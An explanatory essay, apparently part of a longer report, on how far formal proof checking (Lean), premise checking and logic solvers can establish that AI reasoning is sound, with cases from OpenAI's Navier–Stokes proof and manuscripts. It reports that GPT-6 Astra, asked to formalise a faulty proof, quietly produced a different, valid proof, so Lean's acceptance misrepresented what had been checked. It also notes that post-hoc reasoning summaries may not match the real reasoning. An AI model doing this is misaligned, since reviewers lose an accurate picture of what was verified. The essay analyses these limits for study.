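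The outside jury may share some of these blind spots. At the IMO, the official graders gave Nemotron one point each for Problems 3 and 6. Both Nemotron's own judges and the jury (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) put its total at about 32 instead of the official 30, and the whole difference came from those two problems. A two-point difference is little evidence of a general weakness, but it is a reason to distrust the 1.1% figure, because a test that uses the jury as its standard can't detect errors the jury also misses. For the same reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls it circular to train a model with rewards from one family of judges and then evaluate it with that family.

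### Checking the premises

An olympiad proof may use only the premises given in the problem and established theorems. In law or medicine, the premises are claims about the world, and someone has to check whether they are true.

Suppose Maria, whose loan application was refused, asks a chatbot on 10 May whether she can still complain to the regulator. The chatbot searches the web and reasons as follows:

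1. A borrower must complain within 90 days of the lender's letter.
2. The lender's letter to Maria is dated 1 March.
3. Ninety days after 1 March is 30 May.
4. It is now 10 May, so Maria can still complain.

Every step follows, but the web page behind the first claim is out of date. The limit is now 60 days, so Maria's time ran out on 30 April. The argument is valid but unsound. A verifier that checks only the inferences should approve it, and ARES would treat the 90-day limit as a base claim.

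To check this premise, we need to know whether the web page really gives a limit of 90 days and whether the page is right. A program can investigate the first question by comparing texts. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, CLATTER, which splits an answer into claims, finds the passage that should support each one, and tests whether it does. The second question requires more than the text of the answer and its source. A lawyer would want to know when somebody last updated the page, which country's law it describes, and whether that law covers Maria's type of loan.

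The lawyer would also look for missing premises. For example, the regulator might accept late complaints from people who were in hospital, in which case the conclusion could be true. Unlike a mathematical proof, which stays valid no matter what else turns out to be true, a legal or medical conclusion often depends on there being no exception. A list of the claims in an answer does not show what the answer left out.

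ARES can represent doubt about a premise because each base claim can have a probability below 1. If the page has a 70% chance of being right and nothing else supports the conclusion, the conclusion's score cannot be much above 0.7. But someone has to supply the 70% estimate. In ablation tests, ARES generally did best when it treated every base claim as certain, though those tests used synthetic puzzles in which the base claims were true by design.

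Better reasoning does not compensate for false premises. If an answer depends on five retrieved facts and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to June 2025, cite several studies in which reasoning models stated falsehoods more often than ordinary models on tests of factual knowledge. They also warn that false content is harder to spot in a structured and coherent argument, which is a particular danger in healthcare and law.

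A system can make premises easier to check by listing them separately, with their sources. MYCIN did something similar when it printed "You said so" beside a fact the doctor had entered. If the chatbot listed a 90-day limit as a premise of its answer, along with the web page it came from, Maria could call the regulator and ask about that limit.

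## Can formal proof settle whether a model's reasoning is sound?

A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to rely on a human grader or a language model to find errors. Lean is the proof assistant used for most of the recent claims by AI companies. In mathematics, the premises are axioms and earlier theorems, so anyone who accepts the axioms can treat a proof that passes as sound as well as valid. But Lean checks only the formal proof, and people usually read a model's reasoning in ordinary text.

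### How Lean checks a proof

If it is cold and wet, then it is wet and cold. In Lean, this theorem and its proof fit on one line:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Here p is "it is cold" and q is "it is wet". The theorem assumes a proof of "p and q", called h, and the part after `:=` is the proof of "q and p". That proof puts the second half of h, which proves q, before the first half, which proves p. Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because its first part proves p where the theorem requires a proof of q.

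Lean's kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, makes the final decision on whether to accept a proof. Real proofs have too many small steps for people to write them all out, so authors use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps. A tactic can be long and full of bugs, but the kernel still has to check its output. It also has to check a proof from a language model, however confidently or well it is written. The kernel can be so small because it only checks proofs it is given, whereas MYCIN's inference engine had to find its conclusions.

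### What people still have to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. The usual precaution is to also run the proof through checkers written by other people. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps with several checkers, so an invalid step could survive only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

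People also have to accept the axioms. Most mathematicians accept Lean's standard axioms, but an author can add new ones, and could even add the desired theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line. An author can also leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

Definitions are harder to check. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that authors don't have to prove a divisor isn't zero each time they divide. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0, which is true under the library's definition even though ordinary arithmetic leaves division by zero undefined.

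Finally, the theorem has to state what its author meant. If someone formalising a claim about a whole number n accidentally assumes both n > 5 and n < 3, no number satisfies the assumptions and any conclusion follows, so the kernel will accept a proof that n is prime. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the formal statement, and somebody has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. When the article appeared, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming this for the Riemann hypothesis.

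A person can check the statement of a theorem without understanding its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved half of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, exists. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

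### "Every student read a book"

Translating a statement into a formal language is difficult partly because ordinary sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" has two formal readings:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))
- ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The first formula means that each student read at least one book, and the second means that there is one book they all read. If Ana read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*, the first is true and the second is false.

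Suppose a teacher wants to know whether all the students read the same book. A model translates the claim into the first formula and proves it from the library's records. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the students read the same book. The opposite mistake, using the second formula when the first was meant, would be harmless here, because if all the students read the same book, each of them read a book. But if the sentence were a premise, the second formula would add a shared book that isn't in the original text, and a program could then prove conclusions that the text doesn't support.

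Lean cannot detect either mistake because both formulas are well formed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it for every case. But their result is about all possible texts, so a careful translator can still get a particular theorem right, just as programmers can usually tell whether their own programs will stop.

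### Error rates in autoformalisation

Autoformalisation, the machine translation of statements or proofs into a formal language, had high error rates in 2025. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that translated mathematics problems into Lean. A checking program could prove the model's first attempt equivalent to a human translation for 40.5% of the problems in one test set and 26.7% in another. The true error rates were probably lower than these figures suggest, because the program sometimes fails to recognise equivalent statements.

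The human translations are not a perfect standard either. *ReForm* (2025) reports that experts made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the formal statements in existing test sets. Newer models probably translate better, but developers cannot show this by counting how many statements Lean accepts as properly formed, since a properly formed statement can still mean the wrong thing.

### Translating a problem for a logic solver

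One way to use formal methods is to have a language model translate a problem and leave the inference to a conventional program. Pan and colleagues introduced such a system in *Logic-LM* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The language model translates the facts, rules and question into a formal language.
2. A solver, a program that applies fixed logical rules, works out the answer.
3. If the solver reports an error, the language model uses the error message to revise its translation.
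4. The system turns the solver's result back into ordinary language.

Logic-LM improved performance on five sets of logic problems by an average of 39.2% over asking the model for a direct answer and 18.4% over asking it for a chain of thought. The solver's steps are valid, and because they produce the answer, they are also faithful, which a chain of thought may not be.

*LINC* (2023) uses a similar design but takes several translations of each problem and chooses the most common result. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles in simple, computer-generated sentences, a 15.5-billion-parameter model with LINC beat GPT-4 with a chain of thought by 10 percentage points. On FOLIO, which has more natural sentences, GPT-4 did about as well with LINC as with a chain of thought. A solver therefore helps less when the translation is harder.

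Many of LINC's errors came from omitting information that a human reader would supply without noticing. If a text describes Ana as a second-year student, the model may write SecondYear(ana) without stating that second-year students are students. The solver then cannot apply a rule about students to Ana. A model using chain of thought would rarely make this mistake, but it might take an invalid step later.

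Later systems put more effort into the translation. *Divide and Translate* (2025) breaks a complex sentence into simpler parts, translates them in order, and uses a solver to compare the candidate translations. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by engineers at Amazon Web Services, describes a system that checks answers against company policies. A person can help formalise the policy once, and the system then translates each new answer several times and checks whether the translations agree. The paper reports more than 99% "soundness", meaning that the system almost never approves an answer that does not follow from the policy. A system can achieve this partly by refusing to approve doubtful answers.

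*VERGE* (2026) acknowledges that some claims do not translate well into formal logic. It sends logical claims to a solver and commonsense claims to a group of language models, so only part of its verdict rests on a formal check.

### Models that write formal proofs

The other approach is for the model to write the formal proof itself. An early OpenAI system wrote Lean proofs for school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 olympiad, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days of computing.

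AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning. It tried to prove or disprove formal statements, and its reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof. The olympiad graders in the previous section could overlook a gap in a fluent argument, but a proof with a gap fails Lean's check however fluent it is. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were presumably wrong, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them. In the competition, a wrong translation would have meant solving the wrong problem.

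Some companies now publish both a formal proof and a readable one. Ken Ono, Axiom Math's founding mathematician, told Axios that the company aims to pair readable proofs with Lean versions from its system, AxiomProver (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). The pairing is useful only if somebody checks that the two versions match.

### A proposal for theorem-based reasoning

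A system could also borrow the structure of formal reasoning without producing a formal proof. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (Anantharangachar, 2026) proposes a framework that turns a problem into a graph of explicit operations. The framework first chooses a family of theorems, then identifies the objects in the problem and the operations that apply to them. Each operation has a contract that states what must be true before and after it runs.

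For example, to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, the system might use Pythagoras's theorem. The contract would require a right angle, and the operation would calculate √(3² + 4²) = 5. A person could replay the graph to see which theorem the system used and, if the answer was wrong, which operation failed. The graph is much closer to MYCIN's record of its rules than to a chain of thought.

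Anantharangachar tested the framework on tasks drawn from the subjects of existing mathematics benchmarks and on a hand-picked set called the Golden Execution Suite. The tests measured correct answers, how often the system assigned a theorem, how many of its concepts and operations it used, and whether its graphs could be rerun with the same result. Assigning theorems and constructing an ontology for each problem worked reliably. The main bottlenecks were filling in the actual facts of the problem ("state materialization") and satisfying the conditions the operations require.

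These bottlenecks are a serious weakness because they affect the step where the system has to reason about the case in hand. Someone who recognises that a question is about Pythagoras's theorem must still find the lengths of the sides and confirm that the triangle has a right angle. Several of the measures also show only that a component ran, not that it worked correctly. If the system wrongly treated the triangle as right-angled, its graph could still replay perfectly every time.

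The framework does not aim to produce formal proofs, so its graphs lack the guarantee that a kernel provides. It also learns how to assign theorems, and those assignments may be as opaque as any other neural network's output. Its graphs may well be easier to inspect than a chain of thought, but Anantharangachar lists no measure of whether people understand the graphs or can use them to find errors.

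### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would mean the equations fail to model the fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. After a smaller group solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes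 and shared useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its solution 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force. The official problem allows a solution of this kind, so the proof settles it, but it does not show that a fluid can break down without a force. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had learned of his work with Alpöge and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denied this.

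The Lean kernel checked that OpenAI's formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also attributed mathematicians' confidence to the Lean check. They relied mainly on the code because few people could follow the 166-page written proof.

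Mathematicians told NPR that they had learned very little from that text. Gómez-Serrano complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas fitted together. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Mathematicians had wanted a solution partly because it might give them new tools for studying fluids, including turbulence, and checking a proof with a kernel does not supply those tools. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could still help the field after serious rewriting.

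### Two proofs of one theorem

The Lean check may verify a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so the code compiled even though the original argument was wrong.

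The usual procedure encourages such substitutions. A model drafts a formal proof using the written proof as a guide, submits the draft to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the formal proof follows the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the model can produce a formal proof that Lean accepts only by departing from the written one.

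Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One step in the paper bounds the solution of an equation, N⁻¹F, by the size of a given function F. In simplified notation, the two versions are:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F. The two texts also use different arguments in a step about pressure and reach different bounds.

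Because of these differences, the Lean check is not evidence that the paper's own bounds are correct. The differences do not show that the paper is wrong either, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether it is. The Lean proof still reached the final theorem with the weaker bound. To check the paper's bounds, someone would have to referee the paper in the ordinary way, or translate it step by step and then check the translation.

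Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof is verified but hardly anyone can read it, and nobody has fully verified the written proof.

### Where acceptance stands

Mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof in November 2026, two months after its release. Most seem to accept the theorem because of the Lean check, but press reports differed on its status. In late November, Understanding AI wrote that OpenAI had solved the problem, while Hindustan Times wrote that the Poincaré conjecture was the only Millennium problem solved before that month's announcements.

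The Clay Institute could not have recognised the solution by December 2026 even if every mathematician had accepted it. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reports that the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, a breakdown without external force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had yet checked it. Their proof also depends on a numerical certificate (a record of computed values) that they had not yet released.

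### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a much larger set of results from an internal model. It released 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family released.

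About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative put the share released without full verification at about half. That is lower than the roughly 58% without Lean proofs, perhaps because OpenAI counted other kinds of checking.

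Errors appeared within a day, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions or update a citation, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

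The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because most of the manuscripts had almost no readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

Checking those by hand will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Experts cannot easily find errors in a manuscript they cannot follow, so legibility matters most for the results that Lean has not checked.

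### What formal checking cannot reach

A proof about a model of the world does not show that the model is accurate. OpenAI's proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat a fluid as continuous rather than as individual molecules. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the breakdown is a limit of the equations, not something water might do. Similarly, Lean could check the date arithmetic behind Maria's complaint to the regulator, but the proof would assume the out-of-date 90-day limit.

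Many questions also call for judgments that nobody knows how to state as a theorem. Lean could confirm that Maria is entitled to complain, but it couldn't determine whether complaining is worth her time. Even in mathematics, a valid proof may not be interesting. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts related to his field and found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

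A formal proof also does not show how the model found the result. For Navier–Stokes, the internal model found the solution and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version afterwards, so the formal steps cannot be a record of the search. They leave out the failed attempts and the ideas that the agents took from one another. Alpöge had a similar problem with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he published. He chose the general approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he conceded that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

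OpenAI has published some accounts of how its models worked. When it released ten earlier results in August 2026, it included a document describing how the proofs came together. Willison notes that a language model reconstructed this account from reasoning that OpenAI had not published. For the October release, OpenAI provided summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. These may be accurate, but they are post-hoc explanations, and outsiders cannot compare them with the original reasoning.

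OpenAI also said that a single agent had produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt. Sutherland responded in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate its results.
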